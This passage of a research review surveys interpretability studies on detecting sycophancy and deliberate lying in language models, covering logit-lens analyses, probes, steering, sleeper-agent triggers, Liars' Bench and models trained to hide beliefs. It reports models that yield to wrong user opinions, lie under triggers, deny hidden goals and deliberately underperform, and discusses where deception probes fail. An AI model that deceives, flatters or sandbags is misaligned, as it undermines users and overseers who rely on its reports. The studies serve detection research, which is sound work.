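That is a strong correlation, but the score can't serve as a detector, because calculating it requires knowing which pathway is correct. The score is also nearly a measure of the outcome itself, because a model that tends to give the answer with the stronger pathway will usually be wrong when the correct pathway scores low. Bhatia and colleagues say they haven't causally isolated the two pathways and present the account as a hypothesis to test.

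The examples also all have an obvious competitor, either a fish or a famous namesake. If the model never learned the answer and the prompt doesn't supply it, there is no correct pathway to measure, so the score is zero whether the wrong answer has strong competitors or none.

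## Conflict signals as a test for sycophancy

In cases of sycophancy, researchers can identify both competing answers, which they often can't do when a model invents an answer. A sycophantic model adopts a user's mistaken view on a question that it answers correctly when the user gives no opinion. Researchers can therefore run the question with and without the opinion. The run without it shows the model's own answer, which competes with the one the user suggested.

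An internal detector of sycophancy has to improve on the simpler test of deleting the user's opinion from the prompt, asking again, and seeing whether the answer changes. Looking inside the model is worthwhile mainly when that test isn't practical, for example because the user has hinted at a view throughout a long conversation.

### An opinion added to an exam question

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Truth Is Overridden*, tested seven models with about 7 or 8 billion parameters on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects. They added a user opinion, such as "I believe the right answer is B", that always named a wrong option. The models agreed with the user 63.7% of the time on average, with rates from 46.6% to 95.1%. These figures overstate sycophancy because they include questions that a model gets wrong even without the opinion. A model that guessed at random would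 agree a quarter of the time.

They then applied the logit lens to Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. At each layer, they scored each option x by where its logit l_x falls between the lowest and highest of the four:

score(x) = (l_x − l_min) / (l_max − l_min)

Llama's first ten layers don't clearly favour either the right answer or the user's. Between layers 16 and 19, the model increasingly favours the right answer in the plain run and the user's answer in the other. In a second stage, the KL divergence between the two runs' decoded predictions rises steeply in the last layers. Wang and colleagues interpret this as a shift in preference followed by a deeper change in the model's representations. But both measures come from the logit lens, and two predictions that favour different letters will diverge more as each becomes more confident, so the second stage may be the same shift in preference becoming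 stronger.

Wang and colleagues report that the model never developed a strong preference for the right answer when the prompt contained the user's opinion. A detector that looks for late suppression within a single run might therefore find nothing, even though the paper's title suggests that the model favored the right answer at first and then switched.

To test causation, they swapped internal vectors between the runs at the layer where they found the greatest divergence. Inserting the plain run's vector into the opinion run cut Llama's agreement with the user by 36%, and the reverse swap raised agreement to 47%. But the layer they chose for Llama was its last, layer 32, which is followed only by the final normalisation and the output matrix. Swapping the vector there is close to swapping the answer. Swaps at layers 16 to 19 would have given more evidence about where the opinion takes effect.

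### Whether the adviser's expertise matters

Wang and colleagues also had the user claim to be a beginner, an intermediate or an expert. This made little difference. Because the hidden states for the three levels overlapped in a two-dimensional projection, they concluded that models don't represent expertise internally. But such a projection keeps only the largest differences, so it could easily miss a smaller one. They then attributed the same opinions to someone else, replacing "I" with "they". Average agreement with experts fell from 62% to 48%.

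Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen (2026), in *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy*, reached the opposite conclusion about expertise. They gave Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B questions from US medical licensing exams, each followed by a hint that a certain person "thinks the answer is B". The hinted option was always wrong, and it stayed the same while the person varied from a first-year medical student to a board-certified physician. Without a hint, accuracy was about 60%. The physician's hint cut it to 15% in Llama, 29% in Qwen and 34% in Gemma, while the first-year student's had almost no effect. (The study is unclear about whether these figures cover all questions or only those the model first got right.)

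Much of the disagreement disappears in Wang and colleagues' own detailed results, which give the share of answers that agreed with the user or with the other person.

| Model | "I believe", beginner → expert | "They believe", beginner → expert |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-tuned | 48.7% → 45.8% | 23.9% → 35.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, instruction-tuned | 43.0% → 39.5% | 23.5% → 34.1% |
| Mistral 7B, instruction-tuned | 62.6% → 61.9% | 39.5% → 45.5% |
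| OLMoE 1B-7B, instruction-tuned | 77.9% → 77.8% | 51.4% → 60.6% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 51.3% → 58.5% | 45.8% → 47.9% |
| OPT 6.7B | 65.0% → 64.3% | 43.1% → 42.7% |
| Falcon 7B | 91.2% → 88.1% | 77.0% → 70.6% |

Expertise raises agreement by 6 to 11 points in all four instruction-tuned models when the opinion belongs to a third person. Joswin and colleagues, who used only instruction-tuned models and only third-person hints, suggest that models may discount what users claim about themselves. The table is consistent with that explanation.

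Other differences could explain why Joswin and colleagues found a much larger effect. Their advisers held recognised positions in the question's field, whereas Wang and colleagues used general descriptions of skill, such as being able to work independently on common tasks. Joswin and colleagues also put the hint after the question instead of before it. *Token-Level Diagnosis of Sycophancy in LLMs with Attribution-Guided Steering* (2026) reports that moving an authority's wrong claim from before the question to after it made all five tested models yield more often, by up to 9.9 points. This shows that order affects how often models yield, but not that it makes them more sensitive to status. Neither of the two main studies varied these features one at a time.

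The source of a claim also affects the answers of larger models. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) tested two versions of GPT-5.6 (Terra and Luna) and two Claude models (Opus 5 and Sonnet 5) on questions that each model had answered correctly. An unsupported claim shifted their answers more when it came from the user than from a neutral third party, but a credible outside source shifted them far more than the user did.

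### Outweighed or erased

Joswin and colleagues argue that the physician's hint erases the right answer from the model's hidden states. Under the logit lens, runs with and without a hint look alike until a certain layer, where the right answer's probability drops sharply and the hinted answer's rises sharply. The hinted answer stays ahead from layer 17 in Llama, 28 in Gemma and 29 in Qwen. The researchers also trained probes to read the correct letter from runs without hints, then applied them to runs with the physician's hint. The probes' accuracy fell from over 90% to about 5%, below the 25% expected from guessing, on questions where Gemma had switched to the hinted answer, but they still worked on questions where it had resisted.

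These results don't establish erasure. On the questions that later flipped, the correct letter in the plain run was also the letter the model was about to give. A probe that had learned to read the upcoming answer would therefore produce the same pattern, including the fall below chance, because it would confidently report the hinted letter. A better test would train new probes on the hinted runs and see whether they can recover the correct letter on new questions. (Their chance level would be 33%, since a probe could learn that the hinted option is always wrong.)

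One of the study's examples suggests that a model can keep the relevant knowledge even when it follows a hint that contradicts it. When Gemma was asked to reason in writing about a diabetic patient, it correctly concluded that the urine would be low in bicarbonate, both with and without a physician's hint. With the hint, it then chose an option that listed high bicarbonate. But in another case, Qwen changed its reasoning, attributing a caramel-like smell to a different disease so that the hinted treatment would fit.

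What a detector can use depends on whether the right answer is outweighed or erased. Suppose the final logits are 10 for the user's answer, 9 for the right one and 4 for each of the others. The right answer scores 0.83 on Wang and colleagues' scale, so a detector can still read it at the last layer, although an ordinary close call would look the same. If the right answer's logit is also 4, it scores 0 and the last layer doesn't distinguish it from the other losing answers. A detector would then have to compare prompts, or compare layers to find an answer that led earlier. Comparing layers may also fail if the user's opinion kept the right answer from ever leading.

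In a further experiment, Joswin and colleagues subtracted the plain run's vector from the hinted run's at the critical layer for each question, then added the difference back to the plain run. This is equivalent to patching in the hinted run's vector, and it reproduced 63 to 82% of the switches. Most of the hint's influence had therefore reached the answer position by that layer, which in Llama is only about halfway through the network. Adding the average difference over many questions instead worked no better than adding a random vector. The researchers conclude that the authority signal is specific to each question, but the average could also have failed because it combines hints that point to different letters.

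### Heads that attend to doubt

A model can also abandon a correct answer when a user questions it without proposing another. In *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026) asked Gemma 3 4B and Llama 3.2 3B questions from TruthfulQA, then replied with "I don't think that's right, are you sure?" Gemma abandoned 40.7% of its correct answers and Llama 51.7%.

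Linear probes distinguished when the model gave in from when it held firm, with 99.6% accuracy on Gemma's residual stream. Only a small group of attention heads in the middle layers carried a strong signal. Genadi and colleagues then shifted the activations of each kind of component away from the direction its probe had found.

| Intervention | Correct answers abandoned, Gemma | Correct answers abandoned, Llama |
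|---|---|---|
| None | 40.7% | 51.7% |
| Selected attention heads | 34.4% | 25.0% |
| Attention heads, random direction | 45.1% | 42.7% |
| MLPs | 43.9% | 44.4% |
| Residual stream | 41.2% | 44.2% |
| Instruction to stay truthful | 40.7% | 37.5% |

Steering the attention heads worked best. In Gemma, steering the residual stream didn't help, even though its probe was nearly perfect. Steering the heads helped less consistently on other question sets. It lowered Gemma's sycophancy rate from 52.0% to 44.4% on MMLU, but only from 52.4% to 51.5% on a set of science questions.

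The 32 heads with the most accurate probes attended mainly to the user's doubt and the model's apology, while the 32 with the least accurate probes spread their attention over the whole conversation. The heads with the most accurate probes appear to bring in misleading text from earlier in the prompt, like the false induction heads that copy wrong labels. They may respond to doubt whether or not it is justified.

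The near-perfect probe could also be detecting tone. A reply that gives in often begins with something like "You are absolutely correct to question me! My apologies", which a classifier could recognise from the words alone. Genadi and colleagues don't report a text-only comparison. An apology also doesn't reliably show that the model gave in, since one steered reply opened with exactly this apology and then repeated the correct answer.

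A truth detector would not be a substitute. Steering Gemma along a published "truthful" direction made its answers more accurate but didn't change how often it gave in to users. That direction and the sycophancy direction were slightly opposed (average cosine similarity −0.22), so they seem to capture largely different things.

### Commitment sentence by sentence

When a model reasons in writing before it answers, researchers can look for the point at which it sides with the user. *Sycophantic Anchors* (Duszenko, Kazienko and Kocoń, 2026) did this with four reasoning models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, using science questions that each model usually got right in a neutral setting. In each conversation, the user shared worries or personal stakes, then asked one of these questions and suggested a wrong answer.

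In one conversation, the user says that a tsunami destroyed their grandmother's village, then suggests that tidal waves and sedimentation are the most common events at tectonic plate boundaries. The model at first favours the right answer, earthquakes and volcanoes, but its fifth sentence mentions the village and leans towards the user's suggestion.

To measure how much a sentence matters, Duszenko and colleagues had the model finish its reasoning 20 times from just before the sentence and 20 times from just after it:

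importance = accuracy before the sentence − accuracy after it

If 16 of 20 continuations are correct before a sentence and 4 of 20 after it, the sentence's importance is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. In the study, a sentence is a "sycophantic anchor" if its importance is at least 0.5. These labels call for some caution because accuracy must recover before it can fall by 0.5 again, yet for one model the study reports 1,462 such drops and only 360 sentences that raise accuracy by as much.

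Probes distinguished sycophantic anchors from sentences that committed the model to the right answer with 74 to 85% accuracy (chance is 50%). At the end of the prompt, before any reasoning, probes predicted a coming anchor with only 55 to 68% accuracy, compared with 73 to 78% at the anchor. Duszenko and colleagues conclude that sycophancy builds up during the reasoning. They suggest that overriding a known answer leaves a trace that correct reasoning does not.

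A comparison with the visible text supports that in only some of the models. The table uses a looser threshold for anchors, 0.2.

| Model | Accuracy of probe | Accuracy from word frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 91.9% | 76.7% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 75.2% | 72.3% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 74.0% | 74.4% |
| Falcon-H1R-7B | 67.2% | 75.9% |

For Llama, the hidden states clearly add information beyond the text. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the probe did better than the text only when the threshold was strict, and for Falcon it did worse at every threshold. Duszenko and colleagues suspect that the signal in Falcon, which has an unusual architecture, is in components they didn't probe. The simpler explanation is that sycophantic sentences are worded differently. In Llama's reasoning, the word "user" appeared ten times as often in sycophantic anchors as in correct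 ones.

### Working backwards from a hint

A model can also follow a user's answer when it has no answer of its own. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes such a case in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model had to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5, and the user said that they had worked it out by hand and got 4. The model can't easily compute that cosine. It wrote out what looked like a calculation, but its internal features showed it dividing 4 by 5 and presenting the result, 0.8, as the cosine. (The cosine is about 0.76.)

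Anthropic's researchers confirmed this by suppressing the features for "4" and for dividing by 5, which moved the model away from 0.8. When they changed the user's suggested answer, the written steps changed to match it. But on a problem that required the square root of 0.64, which the model can compute, changing the suggestion didn't change the final answer.

This isn't quite sycophancy as defined here, because the model would not have answered correctly without the hint. No correct cosine was competing with 0.8, so a search for a suppressed right answer would have found nothing. The revealing sign was that 0.8, supposedly a result of the calculation, depended on the answer it was meant to produce. Finding such signs is slow. Anthropic says its method takes a few hours of human effort even for prompts of tens of words, and captures only a fraction of the model's computation.

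### Deference that may be reasonable

Changing an answer after hearing someone else's isn't always a mistake. Suppose a model gives answer A a 70% chance and B a 10% chance. A source that is right 90% of the time, and whose errors fall evenly on the three wrong options, says B. By Bayes' rule, the odds of B against A become

(0.10 × 0.90) / (0.70 × 0.033) ≈ 3.9

so the model should switch to B, even if A later turns out to be right. This complicates the medical results. A model that gets 60% of licensing questions right has good reason to listen to a physician, and Joswin and colleagues tested only hints that were wrong.

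Shapira and colleagues argue that sycophancy is this ordinary updating with too much weight on the user's word. The models they tested followed a source more often when it was described as more accurate. When the user and a more trustworthy source backed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer usually sided with the source. The models also behaved much the same whether they were told the user would see the answer or only a private grader would, which is hard to explain if they were mainly seeking the user's approval.

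Shapira and colleagues then looked in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B for a mechanism shared by sycophancy and the acceptance of valid corrections. Using only examples of sycophancy, they selected 1,000 of the billions of weights in each model and set them to zero. The models became less sycophantic and kept most of their general abilities, but they also accepted fewer valid corrections from reliable sources. When the researchers repeated the selection using only claims from reliable sources, about a third of the weights were the same, compared with 70 to 85% when they used new examples of sycophancy, so the two mechanisms are only partly shared.

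The larger models show the same link. On a set of questions where half the suggestions were correct, Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 adopted it 78% of the time. But when the suggestion came from a credible source, Opus still accepted it only 27% of the time, compared with 98% for Sonnet. A low sycophancy score can therefore come from a general reluctance to change an answer.

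It may be possible to reduce sycophancy without also reducing valid corrections. Judging from Genadi and colleagues' accuracy figures, steering the attention heads didn't stop models from correcting their own mistakes after a challenge. The share of questions on which a wrong answer became right rose from about 11% to about 18% in Gemma and fell from about 12% to about 11% in Llama. But the challenges contained no evidence, so the results don't show how the steered models would respond to a well-supported correction.

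### Detectors on unfamiliar kinds of pressure

Shapira and colleagues tested probes on kinds of pressure that were not in the probes' training data, including users who gave a rationale for the wrong answer, said they wanted it to be right, or objected after the model had answered. The probes generalised less reliably to these cases than zeroing the 1,000 weights did, so a probe that works on familiar kinds of pressure may work less well on new ones.

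*Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) tested probes on a larger change, from agreement about facts to agreement about opinions and the reverse. The probes had an AUC above 0.90 on the type they were trained on. On the other type, their AUC fell by 0.06 to 0.07 in Gemma-3-12B and by 0.22 to 0.30 in Llama-3.1-8B. Training on both types removed this drop, but that solution helps only if developers know in advance which types to include.

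Neither test shows whether a probe can tell sycophancy from a justified change of mind. Testing this would require cases where the user is right and the model correctly gives way, matched in tone and wording to cases where the user is wrong. Since the two behaviours share some internal mechanisms, a probe could detect sycophancy well under every kind of pressure and still flag many corrections that a user would want the model to accept.

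## Conflict signals as a test for deliberate false answers

A deliberate false answer can be identical to an honest mistake, so a detector has to find a difference inside the model. Nyoma's *Rift* tests most directly whether internal conflict is that difference, and presents its result as progress on eliciting latent knowledge. It reports almost perfect detection, but in most of its comparisons the lying prompt is also longer than the honest one.

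### The Rift experiment

Nyoma fine-tuned GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium on 25 simple facts and held out 20 others for testing. One version of each model, the "sleeper agent", learned to answer correctly unless the prompt contained a trigger. Another version, the "naive liar", learned only the wrong answers.

| Condition | Model | Prompt | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | Sleeper agent | Question alone | Correct |
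| Deceptive | Sleeper agent | Trigger, then question | Wrong |
| Naive liar | Separate model | Question alone | The same wrong answer |

The naive liar gives the same wrong answers as the deceptive condition, so an internal difference between the two can't come from the answers being wrong.

To measure conflict, Nyoma takes the hidden states at one layer and arranges them in a matrix, with a row for each token and a column for each dimension. A standard technique, singular value decomposition, breaks this matrix into independent directions. The singular values σ_1, σ_2 and so on, sorted from largest to smallest, give the strength of each direction. *Residual rank* is the share of the total that lies outside the top eight:

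residual rank = 1 − (σ_1 + … + σ_8) / (σ_1 + σ_2 + σ_3 + …)

Nyoma averages this over the layers. The idea is that a model holding both the truth and a falsehood has more competing structure, which eight directions capture less well. Residual rank measures how varied the hidden states are, whatever the cause. Unlike the conflict index defined earlier, it doesn't refer to particular answers.

| Model | Honest | Deceptive | Naive liar |
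|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.076 | 0.165 | 0.077 |
| GPT-2 medium | 0.082 | 0.178 | 0.078 |

The deceptive score is more than twice the naive liar's in both models. Nyoma compared the honest and deceptive runs for each question, and the deceptive run scored higher in all 25 pairs. The study describes the test as using held-out facts, but 25 is the number of training facts. A second measure counted how many different tokens ranked first under the logit lens in the upper layers. The top token changed more often for deceptive answers, and in GPT-2 small this separated them from honest answers with an AUC of 0.92 and from the naive liar's answers with an AUC of 0.97.

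Nyoma's claim that the naive liar has "no internal truth" is doubtful. GPT-2 learned from a large body of text before this experiment, and training on 25 wrong answers would not necessarily erase the right ones. If the naive liar kept some right answers, it should have shown some conflict too, but its residual rank is almost the same as the honest model's.

### Why a few extra tokens matter

A matrix can't have more nonzero singular values than it has rows, so a prompt of eight tokens or fewer has a residual rank of zero, whatever the model is computing. A nine-token prompt has one singular value outside the top eight, and a twelve-token prompt has four.

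Suppose the largest singular value is 5 and all the others are 1. With nine tokens, the residual rank is 1/(5 + 8), or 0.077. With twelve, it is 4/(5 + 11), or 0.25. The three extra tokens more than triple the score even if the model isn't lying. Real singular values decrease down the list, so the effect would be smaller. Nyoma's published code does not correct for length.

In the study's printed prompt templates, the deceptive prompt is the honest prompt with the trigger added. A line such as "Q: What is the capital of France? A: Paris" is about twelve tokens long, so even a short trigger makes it noticeably longer. The honest model and the naive liar receive the same prompt and get nearly the same score. Length and the presence of the trigger could therefore explain the whole pattern in the table without any conflict. This is an inference from the templates, since Nyoma reports no token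 counts or length control for the GPT-2 experiments.

A stronger design would also train the sleeper agent to answer honestly when the prompt contains a second word of the same length as the trigger. It would also put the trigger in the naive liar's prompts. If the deceptive runs still stood out, neither length nor the trigger word could explain the difference.

### Lies in ordinary chat models

Nyoma also tested models without fine-tuning. Nyoma instructed Qwen2.5-1.5B, Qwen2.5-7B and Phi-3-mini (3.8 billion parameters) to roleplay, treating a false claim as true and staying in character. Nyoma kept only the facts that a model got right when asked plainly but wrong in the roleplay.

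| Model | Honest | Instructed lie | Hallucination | Lie scored higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.160 | 0.227 | – | 18 of 18 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.198 | 0.279 | 0.227 | 40 of 40 |
| Phi-3-mini | 0.117 | 0.300 | 0.198 | 34 of 34 |

In a separate comparison on the smallest model, hallucinations also scored higher than honest answers (0.208 against 0.176), and Nyoma acknowledges that the measure partly tracks uncertainty in that model. In Phi-3, every lie scored above every hallucination. But the roleplay instructions are much longer than a plain question, so prompt length again contributes to the gap between lies and the other answers.

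Nyoma answers this objection with a test of Qwen2.5-1.5B on 20 geographical facts. Repeating "Note:" in front of the honest prompts made them as long as the lying ones. The honest score rose from 0.160 to 0.179, still well below the 0.238 for lies. The lie scored higher on all 20 facts.

Repeated filler is a weak control because it adds rows to the matrix but few new directions. In the invented example, three different extra tokens raised the score from 0.077 to 0.25. If the three extra rows are instead identical and point in a new direction, they contribute one singular value of √3, and the score rises only to 2/14.7, or 0.14, although the prompt is just as long.

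Real models seem to behave somewhat like this. *Layer by Layer* (2025) measured a related quantity in Pythia-410M and found that longer prompts spread the hidden states over more directions, while repeated tokens sharply reduced the spread in the middle layers. According to *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (2025), the first attention layer can't inherently distinguish a run of one repeated token from a single copy of it. *Attention Needs to Focus* (2026) likewise reports that models can't distinguish identical repeated tokens by their representations alone. Nyoma's filler probably alternates between a word and a colon, so it isn't quite the same case, but it is much more like repeated tokens than like roleplay instructions. A fairer control would be a fiction game of the same length in which the model has to give true answers.

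The bluffing test controls better for prompt length. Nyoma told each model that it knew the answer but had to make the user believe something false to win, and left it to invent the falsehood. He compared this with a cooperative game that covered the same facts and used a prompt of nearly the same length. Qwen2.5-7B lied on 24 of the 35 facts and Phi-3 lied on 11, and every lie had a higher residual rank than the matching true answer.

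This is the study's best evidence, because the model chose its own lie and length can explain little of the difference. But the prompts still differ, as one describes fooling an opponent and the other helping a teammate. The study doesn't compare lies with truthful answers given under the same bluffing prompt. Phi-3 didn't lie about 24 of the 35 facts, and the comparison would be possible for any of these where it knew the answer and told the truth.

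Nyoma then told the models to make their lies sound natural and avoid suspicion. The lies remained perfectly separable from true answers, and their scores rose further to 0.329 in Qwen and 0.371 in Phi-3. Because this prompt was longer still, Nyoma claims only that concealment didn't help. Training a model against a detector can weaken the detector, but Nyoma addresses this only with a one-line preliminary claim that the signature resisted a short training run.

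### Transfer between models, and what didn't work

To compare models with different internal formats, Nyoma described each hidden state by its similarity to the hidden states for 48 neutral prompts. A probe trained on these descriptions in one model could run on another. Probes transferred between Qwen2.5-1.5B, Phi-3 and SmolLM2-1.7B had an average AUC of 0.93. The average was 0.82 when the kind of lie also changed, from roleplay to bluffing or the reverse. A probe trained on English lies reached an AUC of 1.00 in Russian, Chinese, Spanish and German, even with padded prompts.

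Padding had a worse effect on transfer between models. The probes still worked between Qwen and SmolLM2, with AUCs of 0.87 to 0.90. From Qwen to Phi-3, the AUC fell from 0.96 to nearly 0, so the probe ranked almost all the answers backwards. Phi-3 was unusually sensitive to the padding, and Nyoma leaves the question open for that model.

These transfer results are little evidence about conflict in any case. The probes learn from labelled examples and don't use residual rank, so they could be detecting prompts that invite deception. Nyoma raises a similar concern about another test, in which a probe trained on lies about geography worked perfectly on science and history. All the lies used the same roleplay template.

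If the truth were competing with the lie for the output, it might be possible to find it or bring it back. Nyoma tried both. The logit lens recovered the true answer from GPT-2's intermediate layers in only 5 to 15% of cases. Adding a direction that points from lies towards honest answers raised GPT-2 small's correct answers to triggered questions from 7.7 to 10.0 out of 20, averaged over three training runs. (The starting figure suggests that the trigger often failed to produce a lie on held-out facts.)

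In Qwen2.5-1.5B, removing the lie direction restored the true answer in none of eight cases. Adding it to honest runs produced no plausible lies either. Under a looser scoring rule, all eight had at first counted as successes, but the outputs were nonsense, such as "Harmony" instead of "Mercury". Nyoma describes the direction as readable but not writable. The same results would be expected if the direction marks the kind of prompt and plays no part in choosing the answer.

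### Probes that learn what lying looks like

Most deception probes learn whatever separates examples of honest and deceptive behaviour rather than measuring internal conflict, so they can work even if lying involves none.

In 2024, Anthropic researchers built such probes for sleeper agents, models trained to misbehave on a trigger. They used a single question, "Are you a helpful AI?", answered once with "yes" and once with "no". The probes identified the prompts that would set off the bad behaviour with AUCs above 0.99, using only the last token of the prompt. The researchers observed that the models' middle layers strongly represented whether a prompt would trigger misbehaviour. A probe can therefore do very well on a sleeper agent by detecting the trigger, which is also a concern for Rift's GPT-2 experiment.

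In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) built the probe that later work usually uses as its baseline. They trained it on contrasting honest and deceptive instructions, and it reached AUCs of 0.96 to 0.999 on new kinds of deception. With a threshold set to flag 1% of ordinary replies, they reported that it caught at least 96% of deceptive ones. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) could reproduce the 96% only by copying an apparent mistake in the released code, which set the threshold using the pooled scores of individual tokens instead of one average score per reply. With the threshold corrected, the probe caught 73.2% of the lies in a roleplay test.

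Results also vary with model size. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) trained probes to tell deceptive arguments from honest ones. The probes did no better than chance on models with 1.5 billion parameters, reached 70 to 80% accuracy on models above 7 billion, and exceeded 90% on versions trained to reason. The team also found between 20 and nearly 100 separate directions that carried the information, depending on the model. Nyoma's perfect scores on a 1.5-billion-parameter model seem surprising by comparison. The tasks differ, but the contrast would make sense if the roleplay template made Nyoma's lies easy to recognise.

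### Trained liars that may not be lying

Tests that only use lies a model was instructed to tell leave out the case that worries developers most, a model that has learned to lie. Liars' Bench, which Kretschmar, Laurito and colleagues released in 2025, includes both instructed lies and lies that models were trained to tell. Existing detectors performed close to chance on many of its tests.

Such failures are hard to interpret because the models may not have been lying. Suppose researchers train a model to claim that the sky is green. The claim is a lie only if the model still represents the sky as blue. The model might instead have come to represent the sky as green, or have learned to produce the word "green" as a reflex. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) makes a related point about stick insects, whose bodies are highly adapted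 to cause false beliefs, though not strategically. Distinguishing strategic deception from this kind requires knowing how the deceiver would behave in other situations.

Cooney and colleagues found problems of this kind in Liars' Bench itself. In one of its tests, a wrong answer to a harmfully worded question about hazardous science counts as a lie if the model answers correctly when the wording is harmless. An automated check disagreed with 34% of the "lie" labels, partly because many of the questions had a wrong or ambiguous answer key. Llama 3.3 70B, the starting point for many models trained to lie, also made false confessions before any such training. When asked about hidden behaviours it didn't have, it confessed to them 17.5 to 20% of the time, compared with at most 2.5% for two newer Qwen models.

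To get stronger evidence that a model's false answers are lies, Cooney and colleagues trained 13 models that mention a hidden belief in their written reasoning and deny it in their answers. One of them believes that every user is a woman. When asked to translate a sentence about going to a bakery into French, it used the feminine forms "allée" and "contente". When asked directly about the user's gender, it reasoned that it knew the gender and then answered that it had no such information.

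The table gives each detector's median balanced accuracy for instructed lies and for these trained ones. Balanced accuracy is the average of the detector's accuracy on lies and its accuracy on honest answers, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, instructed → trained | AUC, instructed → trained |
|---|---|---|
| Probe in the style of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues | 0.85 → 0.52 | 0.91 → 0.75 |
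| Probe on the reply to "did you lie?" | 0.81 → 0.65 | 0.87 → 0.75 |
| Probabilities of replies to 50 unrelated questions | 0.85 → 0.50 | 0.93 → 0.62 |

Balanced accuracy fell more than AUC, so some of its fall comes from thresholds that no longer fit, but detection got worse on both measures. For the models with a belief about gender, the cause differed by detector. The "did you lie?" probe still worked well on an ordinary model prompted to behave the same way, which suggests that training caused the probe's difficulty. The other two detectors failed in both cases. A language model that read the written reasoning did best, at 0.82, but Cooney and colleagues had kept only lies that the reasoning revealed.

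### A larger probe on the same models

In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) got much better results on seven of the same kinds of models trained to lie. Their training data contains 163,016 conversations, half of which include a falsehood that contradicts something earlier in the conversation. Their most flexible probe is a small transformer that reads six layers and every token of the last exchange. After a model denied having a hidden goal, they added the question "Did you respond truthfully?" and compared the probe's scores for the replies "Yes" and "No".

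The probe had to separate a model's false denials of its own goal from its honest denials of goals it didn't have. It reached AUCs of 0.90 to 0.997 on five of eight models and 0.81 and 0.83 on the two with a belief about gender. On a model that deliberately underperforms at mathematics, its AUC was 0.63, but this rose to 0.93 when the conversation included an example of the underperformance. Hollinsworth and colleagues suspect that without the example, this model may not believe it has the goal.

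Comparing the model's probabilities for "Yes" and "No" is much simpler than using the probe and worked equally well, with a median AUC of 0.913 over the eight models against 0.908 for the probe. As with the logic problems that Villuri and colleagues studied, much of the information was present in the output probabilities even though the chosen answer didn't show it. These results can be explained without assuming that some mechanism suppresses a hidden truth.

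The probes also worked on false answers that the models had not been trained to give for this experiment. Hollinsworth and colleagues asked models developed in China 90 politically sensitive questions and kept the answers that a judge model rated as either fully truthful or maximally deceptive. Every probe reached an AUC of at least 0.98, except on the smallest model. The truthful and deceptive answers also differ in content, so the probes could have relied partly on that difference.

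### Asking the model how much it believes

Asad, Obadinma and colleagues (2026), in *Confidently Deceptive*, took an approach that needs no access to a model's internals. With each answer, the model also reported its "belief", how likely the answer was to be correct, and its "commitment", how firmly it could defend the answer if challenged. Their measure of the gap is

Γ = commitment − belief

In one set of scenarios, Qwen3-32B was told to give a false answer that sounded honest. It rated its commitment to the answer, meaning its willingness to defend it, at 0.44 and its belief in the answer at 0.07. When it was told to sound as certain as possible, its commitment rating nearly doubled to 0.85, while its belief rating hardly changed, at 0.05. In blind comparisons of two deceptive answers to the same prompt, people preferred to follow the one with higher commitment 78% of the time.

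Two benchmarks, DeceptionBench and MASK, put models under pressure without asking them to lie. A separate model read each response's reasoning and answer and judged whether it was deceptive. Low belief identified the deceptive responses with AUCs of 0.88 and 0.86 for Qwen3-32B, and 0.72 and 0.83 for GLM-4.7-Flash. It did better than Γ, the gap between the two reports, in all four comparisons, so asking whether the answer is true is a more useful warning than measuring that gap. When Asad and colleagues added instructed lies, the AUC reached 0.99, though differences between the instructions may explain part of that.

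The model's belief in its answer usually stayed low when it saw the answer again in a fresh conversation, without the original instructions. This rules out that the model was only playing along with the prompt. It also means the method largely fact-checks a visible answer, so it can't show that the model was considering whether the answer was true when it wrote the lie. In a version of Qwen trained to prefer unethical answers, probes recovered the model's recognition of deception with AUCs of 0.92 to 0.96, but Asad and colleagues found no evidence that this signal was active while the model was writing.

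The method failed on models from Liars' Bench that answer yes-or-no questions falsely when the prompt contains a trigger, such as a woman's name. Versions of Gemma and Qwen with that trigger gave their false answers an average belief of 0.84 and 0.87. For the Qwen model, no confidence measure separated false answers from true ones (AUCs of 0.45 to 0.56). The models answered the same questions correctly without the trigger, so they had retained the facts. They may have learned to flip the answer and then rate whatever they had written as true.

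### Whether lying requires conflict

None of these studies measured how strongly a model's components promote the true answer while it lies, so they leave open whether the truth competes with the lie or only helps to produce it. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) uses a task in which the truth has to be present but does not have to compete with the lie. The prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1, and the model has to report it truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. To lie reliably, the model has to know the bit and give the opposite.

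Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B on this game with rewards until it lied to the rival every time. A probe trained to read the true bit from conversations with the ally had an AUC of 0.006 on conversations with the rival. With an ally, the true bit and the answer the model should give are always the same, so the probe could have learned either. With a rival they are opposites, so a probe that tracks the answer will be wrong about the bit almost every time. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation recovered the bit perfectly, which suggests the model had not learned to hide the truth.

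So even a thoroughly practised lie can leave the truth easy to decode, though it may have been especially easy here because the bit was written in the prompt. Practice could still remove any conflict over the output, because a model that has learned "if the listener is a rival, give the opposite" can apply that rule without ever starting to give the true answer. The trigger-trained models that rated their false answers highly may be doing something similar.

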